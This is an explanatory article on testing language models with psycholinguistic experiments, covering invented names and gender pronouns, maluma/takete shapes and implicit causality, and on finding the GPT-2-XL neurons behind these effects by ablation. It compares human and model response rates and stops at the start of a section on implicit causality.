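# Using psycholinguistic experiments to find the neurons behind human-like effects in language models

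## What the method is and what it claims

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people produce and understand language. Its experiments are mostly small and tightly controlled, and many show people responding to features of language that they hardly notice. A language model also takes in text and continues it, so researchers can run the same experiments on it. If the model responds as people do, researchers can look inside it for the few units that produce the response and switch them off, which they could not do with a human subject.

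The sound–gender association is the tendency to infer a person's gender from the form of an unfamiliar name, especially from whether it ends in a vowel or a consonant. English speakers asked to finish the sentence "Although Pelcra was sick…" have only the invented name as a clue to gender, yet they write "she" far more often than when the name is Pelcrad. Slepian and Galinsky (2016) describe the original 1999 experiment, in which people continued "After Corla went to bed…" with "she" but tended to write "he" when the name was Colark.

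Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave sentences of this kind to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a smaller open model. Both used feminine pronouns more often for the names ending in a vowel. That study measured only the models' output. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, studied the neurons (single units of the network) inside GPT-2-XL. They used half of the test sentences to score every neuron by how far it pushed the model towards the pronoun that people tend to choose. They then set the 5 or 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero, or doubled their values, and measured the preference again on the remaining sentences. Setting the top 50 to zero nearly eliminated the preference, while doing the same to 50 random neurons changed almost nothing.

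The researchers applied the same procedure to two more human effects. One is the sound–shape association, the tendency to match invented words such as *maluma* to round shapes and *takete* to spiky ones. The other is implicit causality, in which a verb suggests who caused the event. In "Gary scared Anna because…" the verb suggests Gary, and in "Gary feared Anna because…" it suggests Anna.

### What a psycholinguistic experiment consists of

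The experiment starts from a theory that predicts a difference. English women's names end in vowels more often than men's names, so a person who has learned this pattern should be more likely to use "she" when a new name ends in a vowel.

To test the prediction, the experimenter writes item pairs, each made up of two sentences that differ only in the feature under study. For example, one sentence uses the name Pelcra and the other uses Pelcrad, with the rest of the wording unchanged. A model's general tendency to write "he", or an effect of the sentence mentioning sickness, would influence both versions equally and so cannot explain a difference between them.

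The method needs responses that can be counted. Cai and colleagues used a script to extract the pronouns from each completion, asked a native speaker to judge the completions the script could not settle, and excluded those that gave the character no gender. When Duan and colleagues ran the task on people, 54% of responses treated the vowel-ending names as feminine, against 7% for the consonant-ending ones. People were almost evenly split on vowel-ending names such as Pelcra, so the effect is the difference between the two percentages.

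One pair of names is weak evidence, since any single name may remind people of something. Cai and colleagues therefore used 16 items and tested whether the difference holds across them, given how much they vary. They also ran each item 1,000 times. The repetition gives a very precise estimate of a model's response to Pelcra, but it adds no new names, and the number of names limits how far the result generalises.

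### The parts of a transformer that matter here

GPT-2-XL is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Invented names are usually split into several tokens. According to Cai and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide Pelcrad into *Pel*, *cr* and *ad*. The "sound" in the sound–gender association therefore reaches the model only as spelling, in pieces that may not match syllables. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token.

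Inside the model, each token position starts out as a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the list. Each computes an output and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write this out as a sum, which in slightly simplified form is

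$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting list, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the attention module and the feed-forward block in layer $k$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the Pelcra sentence, attention has to carry whatever the model has extracted from the name's ending to the position just before the pronoun.

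The neurons sit in the feed-forward blocks. A block expands the list into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each unit there, and projects the result back to the original width. A neuron is one unit of that hidden layer. In the account of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, neuron $j$ has the activation

$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

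where $\mathbf{x}$ is the (normalised) residual stream at that position and $b_j$ a constant. The neuron then adds $a_j\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{j}$ to the stream. The input weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{j}$ determine when the neuron becomes active, and the output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{j}$ determine what it does when it is. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons of quite different sorts in models of the GPT-2 family. One becomes active more or less exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Others, in late layers, raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns.

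Ablation, as Duan and colleagues used it, sets $a_j$ to zero, which removes the neuron's term from the sum. Doubling sets $a_j$ to $2a_j$, so the term counts twice. Either change can also alter the outputs of later layers, because they all take the altered stream as input.

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, according to a table in *MARS-M* (2025), a paper on training methods. The hidden layer of each feed-forward block has 6,400 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream, so there are 48 × 6,400 = 307,200 neurons to choose from. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project that generated a short description of every one of them, gives the same figure. Fifty neurons are about one in 6,000. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, and it is tiny and weak by the standards of 2026. Duan and colleagues list its age and size among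 the limits of their study and say they lacked the computing resources for a larger model.

At the end of the stack, the model turns the residual stream into one score per token in its vocabulary, the logit. To get probabilities, it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all tokens. Since "she" and "he" share that total, it cancels when one takes their ratio:

$$\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})} = e^{\,z_{\text{she}} - z_{\text{he}}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_{\text{she}} - z_{\text{he}} = \log\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}$$

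Suppose the logit is 14.7 for "she" and 14.0 for "he". The difference is 0.7, and $e^{0.7}$ is about 2, so "she" is about twice as probable as "he". The probabilities might be 20% and 10%, or 2% and 1%, with the rest spread over other words. The logit difference is the same in both cases, so it suits an experiment that compares only two words.

Duan and colleagues call the token that fits the human pattern the target and its competitor the distractor. The target is "she" after Pelcra and "he" after Pelcrad, so a model can prefer "he" after both names and still show the effect. For example, if "he" leads by 0.2 after Pelcra and by 1.4 after Pelcrad, the logit differences (target minus distractor) are −0.2 and +1.4, which average 0.6. If "he" led by the same amount after both names, the average would be zero.

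### Correlation, decodability and cause

Someone who wants to link a neuron to the ending of a name could record its activation over many sentences and find that it is higher after names ending in *-a*. This is a correlation, and the neuron may be responding to vowel endings, foreign-looking names, or something else that tends to occur with *-a* names. OpenAI's neuron descriptions are also correlational, and OpenAI warns that even high-scoring ones may fail on unfamiliar text because "they are simply describing a correlation".

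A more systematic approach is to train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the activations whether the name ended in a vowel. If the probe succeeds on new names, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this is a practical problem. They used three methods to rank a multilingual model's neurons by relevance to grammatical features such as number and tense. They then tested each ranking by how well a probe did with only the top neurons and by how much altering those neurons changed the model's predictions. The method that did best on the second test did not excel on the first. The neurons that encode a feature only partly overlapped with those the model uses for it.

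*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

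Causal evidence comes only from changing a neuron and observing the behaviour, as ablation and doubling do. (Duan and colleagues call the half of their sentences used to select neurons "probing stimuli", but they trained no probe. Their selection score also estimates a neuron's effect on the output.) Causal evidence has limits too. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often it refuses, this shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that these activations are *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

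### The inference and its four premises

Duan and colleagues conclude that abilities such as implicit causality are "likely encoded in specific sets of neurons". Set out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The model shows the effect.
2. The effect is human-like.
3. Removing a few selected neurons removes the effect, and removing the same number of random neurons does not.
4. Those neurons serve this effect and not something broader.

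From these it is supposed to follow that the competence is encoded in those neurons.

The method can find the neurons behind an effect only if the model reliably shows that effect. The evidence for this is shaky for names and gender, because GPT-2-XL's preference on the held-out sentences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Whether the effect is human-like is a separate matter. A model could favour "he" after Pelcrad because the token *ad* often ends men's names in its training text, an explanation that Cai and colleagues raise. Perhaps people do something similar with the ends of names. But a model that had learned facts about particular tokens, and nothing about vowels and consonants, would behave differently from people on names whose tokens and sounds were associated with different genders.

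The ablation result is the main causal evidence, and two features of the design strengthen it. Duan and colleagues selected neurons on one half of the sentences and tested them on the other, so the result cannot come merely from neurons that happened to fit the first half. The comparison with random neurons shows that not just any small amount of damage removes the effect. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because most of the 307,200 neurons presumably have almost no influence on the choice between "she" and "he", and a random draw of 50 will consist almost entirely of those.

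The method's most important premise concerns what the neurons do. A late neuron might raise "she" and lower "he" whenever the person seems to be a woman, whatever the evidence. It would be active after Mary, after "the queen" and, more weakly, after Pelcra. It would score high in the selection, and removing it would shrink the sound–gender effect, even though it had nothing to do with how names sound. Excluding such neurons requires showing specificity, meaning that removing the selected neurons harms the effect and leaves other abilities alone. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) adopts a stronger standard from neuroscience, the double dissociation, in which removing set A harms task A and spares task B, while removing set B does the reverse. Researchers now run such tests on a large scale. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges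 in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations across all pairings of 46 tasks.

A failed dissociation is harder to interpret because a competence may not be localized in individual neurons, if it is localized at all. Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a model can keep two functions separate without dedicating neurons to either. Saha and colleagues found this in small networks they had trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, ablating individual neurons produced no double dissociation between two of the tasks, but removing directions that each mixed many neurons produced a clear one.

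Even if all four premises hold, "encoded in" is a strong phrase for what an ablation shows. The neurons may only pass on a result computed earlier in the model, in which case they are necessary for the effect but don't contain the knowledge behind it. Duan and colleagues also conclude that where a model lacks an ability, it has no specialised neurons for it. They base this on the sound–shape association, which GPT-2-XL did not show. Since there was no effect for ablation to remove, the experiment would have given much the same result whether the model had no neurons sensitive to the sound of *maluma* or had some that did not affect its answer.

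## The human effects: names and gender, sounds and shapes, verbs and causes

We can judge whether GPT-2-XL's choice between "she" and "he" after an invented name is human-like only if we know what people do with such names and why. Psychologists have documented the behaviour well but disagree about its cause. Their disagreement is useful here because the rival explanations predict different behaviour on new names.

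### The sounds of English names

The final vowel is one of several features that are more common in English women's names than in men's. Slater and Feinman documented these features in 1985, using the names of 489 college students. Fredrickson recounts their findings in *Phonological Cues to Gender in Sex-Typed and Unisex Names*. The women's names had more syllables and were more often stressed after the first syllable. Over half of the women's names ended in a vowel, and most of the others ended in a resonant consonant such as *n* or *l*. Men's names were much more likely to end in a consonant, especially a harder one such as *t* or *s*. Cutler, McQueen and Robinson (1990) examined 1,667 names from a dictionary of first names and also found that women's names more often had three or more syllables and less often had stress on the first.

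Barry and Harper (1995) turned these differences into a score. A name gets −2 to +2 points for its length and stress, and another −2 to +2 for its last sound, with positive points for features typical of women's names. Among popular names from 1950 and 1990, 72% of the women's names scored above zero, against 17% of the men's. The scale gets some names badly wrong. Joshua, for example, scores +3 because it has three syllables and ends in schwa, the weak "uh" sound that also ends Donna.

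By the same rules, Pelcra, with the stress on *Pel*, gets −2 for being a two-syllable name with six sounds and +2 for its final schwa, for a neutral total of 0. Pelcrad gets −2 on both counts, for a total of −4, the most masculine score possible.

### The 1999 study and its neural network

Cassidy, Kelly and Sharoni (1999) tested whether English speakers have learned these patterns. In one experiment, which Fredrickson describes, children and adults matched invented names to male and female paper dolls. Some of the nine pairs of names differed in the last sound (Stoka and Stokat), some in the number of syllables (Foop and Falrobon), and others only in stress (*duvet* stressed on the first or the second syllable). Both groups tended to follow the patterns in real names, and the children, who were about four years old on average, chose much like the adults.

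The second experiment was the sentence-completion task with Corla and Colark, which researchers later adapted for language models. It used 34 invented names, in pairs that differed in stress, last sound or number of syllables. Nobody asked the adult participants about gender, but the pronouns they used for these names followed the gender patterns in real names.

Stress best predicted which doll got each name, and the number of syllables best predicted the pronoun. The last sound was a weaker cue in both experiments. The item pairs for GPT-2-XL vary only the ending, so they test one part of what English speakers know about names.

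Fredrickson has a reasonable worry about these experiments. Corla is one letter away from Carla, and the list also included Steban and Dirg, which are close to Stephen and Dirk. Someone who reads Corla and thinks of Carla will write "she" without knowing anything about final vowels. It is harder to see which familiar name would do the same for Falrobon, so the worry probably doesn't account for the whole result, but it does apply to the best-known example. (Participants who read names, as opposed to hearing them, can also go by the spelling.)

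Cassidy, Kelly and Sharoni also trained a neural network to tell men's names from women's by sound, 25 years before anyone looked for the corresponding neurons in GPT-2-XL. Their tiny network had 44 input units for features such as the number of syllables and the position of the stress, 15 hidden units, and two output units for "male" and "female". During training, the researchers fed in one name at a time, and a learning rule adjusted the connections to bring the output closer to the right answer. They trained the network on 392 common names and tested it on another 98. Over ten runs, it classified 80% of the test names correctly.

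The outputs varied by degree. Christopher produced 0.94 on the "male" unit and Daniel only 0.76, which makes sense given how similar Daniel is to Danielle. The network also learned cues that earlier studies had missed. For example, it treated names that begin with a consonant cluster as more male.

This network reproduced the human effect only in a limited sense, because it was given the correct gender of every training name and a hand-made description of the name's sounds. GPT-2-XL had neither. The result shows that the sound of an English name carries a good deal of information about gender, and that a simple learner with no special knowledge of language can extract it. A project that NIH (2003) funded at Bryn Mawr College was based on the same idea. Its funding summary contains the prediction that if people pick up the cues through general statistical learning, non-native speakers and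 children with specific language impairment should acquire them normally, but it contains no results.

The network's scores also track how people use names. Some boys' names, such as Dana and Jamie, come to be used for both sexes. Sedivy (2013), in *The More Names Change, the More They Sound the Same*, explains that names with very male scores remained boys' names, while parents more often gave the less male-sounding ones to girls. In another experiment by the same team, people preferred to match male-scoring invented brand names with products like power tools and female-scoring ones with cosmetics. This suggests that the sentence-completion result is relevant outside the laboratory.

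### Convention or resemblance

Convention or iconicity could explain why a final vowel suggests a woman. If the link is conventional, English speakers have learned it from names like Anna and Maria, and the pattern could just as well have been reversed. Iconicity is a resemblance between sound and meaning. On this view, people match sounds that seem soft or small with women because stereotypes present women as soft or small.

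The case for convention rests largely on history. Fredrickson summarises an analysis of popular names in England and Wales by Hough (2000), which found that girls' names more often have Latinised forms, while boys' names more often come from Hebrew and Germanic sources. Many women's names are also men's names with something added, like Roberta from Robert. *The sound of gender* (Ackermann and Zimmer, 2021) gives the German example of Martin and Martina. The added *-a* supplies a final vowel and an extra syllable and moves the stress away from the start of the name, which explains why these cues go together. Fredrickson objects that Latin also had men's names and German also had women's, so the history doesn't explain why English took its women's names from one and its men's names from the other.

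Slepian and Galinsky (2016), in *The Voiced Pronunciation of Initial Phonemes Predicts the Gender of Names*, argue for iconicity in the first sound of a name. They claim that a voiced first sound, one that makes the vocal cords vibrate (the *b* in "bear" as against the *p* in "pear"), sounds harder and so suits a man. They found the pattern in US records covering 270 million people and in experiments with invented names. How hard or soft a name sounded statistically accounted for the link between voicing and gender, and the link depended on how far participants endorsed the stereotype of hard men and soft women. This does not explain the final vowel, and Slepian and Galinsky say it is unclear why so many women's names end in schwa, though they mention Latin as a possible source.

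If a sound is feminine by nature, it should be feminine in unrelated languages too. Ackermann and Zimmer tested this on the 30 most popular names for each sex in 13 countries. They rated the last sound of every name for sonority, roughly how resonant it is, on a scale from 1 for sounds like *t* to 10 for an open *a*. They also counted the vowels in the rest of the name that are made further back or lower in the mouth, such as *a*, *o* and *u* rather than *i* and *e*.

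| Country | Median sonority of last sound, women / men | Mean number of *a*, *o*, *u*-type vowels before the last sound, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 10 / 4 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Germany | 10 / 5 | 0.7 / 1.0 |
| Turkey | 8 / 4 | 0.6 / 1.2 |
| Japan | 9.5 / 9 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| China | 5 / 5 | 0.8 / 1.1 |

The ending distinguishes women's names from men's in Poland and Germany but not in Japan or China. The Pelcra items vary the ending, so this is good evidence that their effect is a convention of particular languages. But in the more diverse of the two samples, men's names had more *a*, *o*, *u* type vowels inside the name in every country, and the size of the gap did not vary detectably between countries. These vowels tend to suggest large size, so Ackermann and Zimmer regard this one feature as a candidate for iconicity. The gaps are small, however, and with 60 names per country the test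 would miss moderate differences between countries.

The two forces can even link the same sound to different genders. In the Indo-European languages studied, an *a* at the end of a name is associated with women, while an *a* earlier in the name is associated, more weakly, with men.

Popular names show what parents choose, which may differ from what listeners infer, so Sullivan and Kang ran an experiment in *Interacting Sound Symbolic Patterns*. They chose Korean because it goes against the usual association of vowels with size. Across languages, vowels made with the tongue high in the mouth tend to suggest small things. But in Korean sound-symbolic words, /u/ suggests large things and the lower vowel /o/ suggests small ones. For example, *tultul* describes a large object rolling and *toltol* a small one. Consistent with this pattern, Korean men's names contain /u/ more often.

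Forty Korean speakers and forty English speakers listened to invented Korean names, including five pairs that differed only in having /o/ or /u/ in the second syllable. They rated each name from 1 (definitely female) to 6 (definitely male). The Korean speakers rated the /u/ names 0.23 points more male than the /o/ names. The English speakers rated them 0.12 points less male, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. So people extend a pattern peculiar to their own language to names they have never heard, and outsiders don't share it. The result is weaker evidence about whether English speakers have the supposedly universal pattern. Sullivan and Kang point out that the Korean /o/ is made quite high in the mouth, so English listeners may have had trouble telling the two vowels apart.

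An earlier experiment is consistent with iconicity but does not establish it. Cai and Zhao (2019), also in a paper called *The sound of gender*, played real names from Min, a language of south China, to English and German speakers who had never been exposed to it. The listeners rated the men's names as more male-sounding. They relied on syllables that end in a consonant, which are more common in Min men's names. English and German speakers could have learned this cue from their own languages, and it happened to work for Min too.

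On balance, convention explains the final vowel and iconicity may explain some of the rest.

### The assumption that a person is male

People also tend to assume that someone is a man when they lack information about the person's gender, regardless of how the name sounds. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024), in *Biased inferences about gender from names*, measured this bias with sentence completions much like the ones for invented names. Their 457 participants continued passages such as "Jordan woke up early to walk the dog. After making coffee…". One group saw only first names, another only surnames, and a third both.

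After a surname alone, participants wrote "she" in 8% of completions and "he" in 82%. With first names, they wrote "she" in 44% and "he" in 49%. The first names ranged from clearly masculine to clearly feminine and were close to balanced overall.

This experiment leaves it less certain whether the male bias persists when a first name is given. Participants used "he" and "she" almost equally often after full names, and the overall shortage of "she" was not statistically significant when the analysis stopped grouping completions without a gendered pronoun with "he". In a second experiment, participants read short stories and later had to say what gender each character was. They still favoured "male", even for characters with first names, which also makes it unlikely that the bias is only a habit of writing "he" for people in general.

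In the human data for the GPT-2-XL study, people treated the consonant-ending names as feminine 7% of the time, about the rate Gardner and Brown-Schmidt found for bare surnames. Some readers may well take Pelcrad for a surname and assume by default that it belongs to a man. The final consonant may therefore contribute little, and nearly all of the effect may come from the vowel in Pelcra, which raises the feminine share from a very low baseline to 54%. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different people and sentences. Settling the question would require a third kind of name, with an ending typical of neither sex.

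The final vowel is also probably a stronger cue to gender than Barry and Harper's scale allows. Pelcra scores zero on that scale, which should make it neutral. Since people default to "he", they should mostly use "he" for a neutral name, but they split about evenly on names like Pelcra.

### Sounds and shapes

The sound–shape association goes back to 1929, when the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler showed people a curvy figure and a spiky one and asked which was *baluma* (later *maluma*) and which was *takete*. Most chose *baluma* for the curvy figure. In a modern version that Slepian and Galinsky cite, 95% of participants matched *kiki* to the spiky object and *bauba* to the round one. The usual explanation is iconicity, meaning that the words sound like the shapes. The sounds of *kiki* are sharp and quick, while those of *bauba* are rounded and relaxed. Iconicity is a more plausible explanation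 here than for the final vowels of names, because English has no convention for naming such shapes that people could have learned, and researchers have found the effect in four-month-old infants. However, in a 2005 review, Westbury judged the evidence for sound symbolism rather weak, partly because many experiments used only a handful of words and made their purpose obvious.

The association extends to real first names, which connects it with gender. People find that Bob suits a round shape and Kirk a spiky one, and they tend to associate women with round shapes and men with spiky ones. *The Emergence of Name Sound Symbolism in Children* (Liaw, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) compared children aged five to seven with adults and found both associations weaker in the children. The children already linked gender with shape, but the link between a name's sound and a shape developed later. So people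 seem to need some experience before they apply the effect to names, even though it looks like natural resemblance.

### Verbs and causes

Implicit causality, which Garvey and Caramazza described in 1974, depends on the meaning of the verb. Verbs of emotion involve a stimulus, who causes the feeling, and an experiencer, who has it. Gary is the stimulus in "Gary scared Anna", but Anna is the stimulus in "Gary feared Anna". When the sentence continues with "because", people expect to hear about the stimulus.

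One character is a man and the other a woman, so the pronoun shows which of them the reader has in mind. A general preference for "he" would look like treating Gary as the cause, but that preference cancels out within an item pair.

### The human baselines

Duan and colleagues collected human responses for all three tasks, with these results:

| Task | Item pairs | Response counted | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
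| Sound–gender association | 16 | Treats the person as a woman | 54% for names ending in a vowel, 7% for names ending in a consonant |
| Sound–shape association | 20 | Chooses the round shape | 83% for words like *maluma*, 37% for words like *takete* |
| Implicit causality | 32 | Takes the subject as the cause | 93% for verbs like *scare*, 14% for verbs like *fear* |

Implicit causality is by far the largest effect, with a gap of 79 percentage points, compared with 47 for names and 46 for shapes. The published regression coefficients exaggerate this difference. The coefficients for names (3.39) and shapes (2.28) are close to what the raw percentages imply, but the coefficient for implicit causality is 25.50, while the percentages imply about 4.4. The high coefficient is probably a by-product of fitting the statistical model, and the percentages are a better guide to the size of the effects.

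Each participant did ten trials, one per experiment. The other seven experiments belonged to a separate study, evidently the one in *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares 20 language models with people. If so, the participants were native English speakers in the UK and the US with an average age of 45. Of the 2,205 who took part, 1,905 remained after the researchers removed people who rushed, failed attention checks or were not native speakers. The session took about eight minutes, and the order of the tasks was random.

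Each participant got a single trial because people learn during an experiment. Someone who sees Pelcra, Pelcrad and a dozen similar names may work out what is being tested and start to answer by rule. A language model that receives each item in a fresh prompt can't do this, so single trials make the comparison fairer. They may also explain why the shape effect is so much smaller than the 95% for *kiki* and *bauba*, where participants could compare the two words.

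Single trials also have a drawback, because one answer per person doesn't show how sure that person was. The 54% for vowel-ending names is a figure for a population. Each reader may be more or less undecided about Pelcra's gender, or about half may be sure Pelcra is a woman and the rest sure Pelcra is a man. A model that gives "she" a probability of 54% would match the human rate in either case, but it would resemble an individual reader only in the first.

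### What the theories predict on new items

Every account of the sound–gender association predicts more "she" after Pelcra than after Pelcrad, so researchers can't use that difference to distinguish between the accounts. The accounts make different predictions for other names, and researchers can test a model on as many of those as they like.

If the association is a learned convention, the other cues should matter as well. A long name like Falrobon should lead to "she" more often than Foop, and a name with several feminine features should do so more often than a name with one. Stress is a special case because a model that only reads text can't distinguish the two pronunciations of *duvet*, which are spelled the same. A learned convention should also vary by language, so a final vowel should matter a lot for Polish names and almost not at all for Japanese ones.

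Fredrickson's point about Corla leads to a different prediction. If readers infer gender from the most similar familiar name, the ending should not matter when the two suggest different genders. For example, readers should use "he" for the invented name Boshua, which ends in a vowel but resembles Joshua.

Iconicity predicts that, in any language, *i* and *e* inside a name will suggest a woman and a voiced first sound will suggest a man. A model could show both effects without iconicity, because the names themselves follow these patterns and the model can learn them from text like any other convention. Languages like Korean are more informative because their names go against the general tendency. Iconicity also implies that the gender and shape effects should occur together, since softness is supposed to link certain sounds to both round shapes and women. A model with the gender effect but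 no shape effect, which is roughly the pattern in GPT-2-XL, seems more likely to have learned conventions.

The male default should make "he" more likely for all the names, whether or not they end in a vowel, and its effect should be strongest when the name gives no clue to gender, as with a surname alone.

For sounds and shapes, the iconic account predicts that the effect will carry over from *maluma* and *takete* to new words made of similar sounds. For implicit causality, the choice of cause should depend on each person's role in the event rather than their position in the sentence. In "Anna was scared by Gary because…", the cause should still be Gary, although Anna is now the subject. A model that had only learned to continue with the subject after *scared* would choose Anna.

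## How language models behave in the same experiments

The three tasks that Duan and colleagues gave to GPT-2-XL come from a set of twelve psycholinguistic experiments that Cai and colleagues ran on ChatGPT and Vicuna. The set has two experiments at each of six levels: sounds, words, syntax, meaning, discourse and sensitivity to who is speaking. Cai and colleagues preregistered all twelve, fixing the materials and planned analyses before collecting data. ChatGPT showed the human pattern in ten and Vicuna in seven.

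ChatGPT and Vicuna both failed to reliably reproduce two human effects. People tend to choose the shorter of two equivalent words, such as "math" over "mathematics", when the context makes the word predictable. They also use context to decide who had the rifle in "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle". If the context mentions two poachers, people are more likely to take the rifle as identifying which one was killed. Vicuna also lacked three effects that ChatGPT showed, involving implausible sentences, overlooked errors and inferences that connect two sentences.

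An experiment counted as a success in this count if the difference between conditions was statistically significant and in the same direction as in people, whatever its size. For example, one success was that ChatGPT used American expressions 93% of the time with an American user and 91% with a British one. It chose the short word 26% of the time in predictable contexts and 20% in neutral ones, but this did not count because the difference was not significant. Yet when Cai and colleagues compared ChatGPT with people directly on that task, they found no significant difference in how strongly the context affected the choice. So "ten out of twelve" is a rough guide at best, and the rates are more informative.

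### The three tasks

The table compares the models' results with the human rates from the GPT-2-XL study. The comparison is approximate because the two studies presented the tasks differently. For implicit causality, Cai and colleagues report how often a model treated the object as the cause, so the table subtracts that rate from 100% to match the human figures.

| Task and response | Condition | People | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
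|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound–gender: feminine pronoun | Name ends in a vowel | 54% | 71% | 40% |
| | Name ends in a consonant | 7% | 25% | 2% |
| Sound–shape: "round" | Words like *maluma* | 83% | 79% | 38% |
| | Words like *takete* | 37% | 49% | 32% |
| Implicit causality: subject is the cause | Verbs like *scare* | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| | Verbs like *fear* | 14% | 5% | 11% |

ChatGPT's gap between the two kinds of name is 46 percentage points, almost exactly the human gap of 47, but it used feminine pronouns more than people did for both kinds. Vicuna's gap is only 38 points, yet its two rates are closer to the human ones. Which model is more human-like depends on whether one compares the gaps or the rates. (The excluded completions, which gave the character no gender, made up 24% of ChatGPT's answers and 8% of Vicuna's.)

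The neuron research compares the gaps between paired items, which cancels any general leaning towards "he" or "she". HLB, the benchmark of 20 language models, instead scores a model by how closely the distribution of its answers matches that of people's answers over ten psycholinguistic experiments. A model can therefore show every effect on the list and still score poorly on HLB if its effects are much stronger than the human ones or start from a different baseline. HLB's main finding is that models which did better on other benchmarks were not necessarily more human-like, and were sometimes less so.

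Vicuna's result for shapes shows that a statistically significant difference can mean little. It called most words spiky, whatever they sounded like, and the gap of 6 points between round-sounding and spiky-sounding words was just large enough to be significant (p = .019). Cai and colleagues also checked whether the words a model most often called round were the ones that people found round. Across 18 words, the correlation was 0.85 for ChatGPT and 0.18 for Vicuna, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few words. Both models count as having the sound–shape association, but only ChatGPT's answers resembled people's word by word.

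Implicit causality is the clearest case. Both models separated the two kinds of verb even more sharply than people did.

ChatGPT's better overall record may reflect its size or training, but Cai and colleagues also tested the two models differently. Sessions with ChatGPT were hard to get in early 2023, so they gave it many items in each conversation, but gave Vicuna only one.

### The same names under three procedures

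That difference in procedure turns out to matter a good deal. Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, a paper that introduces software for running such experiments, repeated the name task on GPT-3.5, Llama-2 7B and a newer version of Vicuna, each time in three ways:

- **Many trials per conversation.** The model completed one sentence after another, with its earlier answers still in the context. This is how most experiments on people work.
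- **One trial per conversation.** Every sentence came in a fresh conversation.
- **Token probabilities.** The model received only the fragment, without instructions, and the researchers recorded how probable "he" or "his" and "she" or "her" were as the next token.

All three used the same 16 sets of names. The table gives the feminine share for names ending in a vowel and for names ending in a consonant. In the last row, this share is the probability of the feminine pronouns divided by the total probability of all four pronouns, calculated from the published averages.

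| Procedure | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 7B | Vicuna 1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many trials per conversation | 64% / 34% | 38% / 11% | 42% / 21% |
| One trial per conversation | 68% / 8% | 63% / 12% | 36% / 7% |
| Token probabilities | 43% / 17% | 43% / 16% | 42% / 21% |

(The text of the paper has Vicuna's two values in the last row the other way round. This looks like a slip, since the regression coefficient is positive and the text describes the trend as similar to that of the other models.)

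The effect appears in every cell, and all nine differences are statistically significant, which is decent evidence that it is not an accident of one model or one prompt. In GPT-3.5, however, its size varies with the method. The gap doubles from 30 to 60 points when each name gets its own conversation, but is only 26 points when measured by token probability.

Earlier answers evidently interfere with later ones, but the effect differs between models. GPT-3.5 became much less likely to use "she" for names like Pelcrad when given each name in isolation, while its rate for names like Pelcra hardly changed. In Llama-2 it was the other way round. The instructions also differed slightly between the two procedures, so the conversation history may not explain the whole change.

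The human participants in the GPT-2-XL study saw a single name each, so the middle row is the fairest comparison with them. The models' rates for consonant-ending names such as Pelcrad (8%, 12% and 7%) are close to the human 7%, but their rates for vowel-ending names such as Pelcra range from 36% to 68%, on either side of the human 54%. This is roughly what we would expect if the low rates for consonant endings come mostly from a default towards "he", and the models differ in how far a final vowel overcomes that default.

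Token probability is the measure closest to the logit difference used in the neuron research. It requires no sampling, coding of answers or instructions, so it also works on models like GPT-2-XL that weren't trained to follow instructions. But it captures only continuations that begin with the pronoun. After "Although Pelcra was sick", a writer may well put a comma or a few more words first, and the model's predictions about who Pelcra is would then show up later in the sentence. For GPT-3.5, the measure was also limited because OpenAI's interface revealed only the five most probable tokens.

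Duan, Li and Cai tested whether the names with a large effect under the second procedure also had a large effect under the third, as they should if the two procedures measured the same thing. For each of the 16 items, they calculated how much more feminine the answers were for the vowel version than for the consonant version under each procedure, then correlated the two sets of results. The correlation was 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Vicuna and 0.43 for Llama-2. They call all three correlations significant, but the one for Llama-2 is not (p = .099).

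Squaring these correlations shows that the two procedures share between a fifth and two fifths of the variation between items, although sixteen items are too few to estimate this well. Still, a researcher who selects neurons by how they affect the next token is using a measure that only partly predicts which names will show the effect when the model writes whole sentences.

### Implicit causality before chatbots

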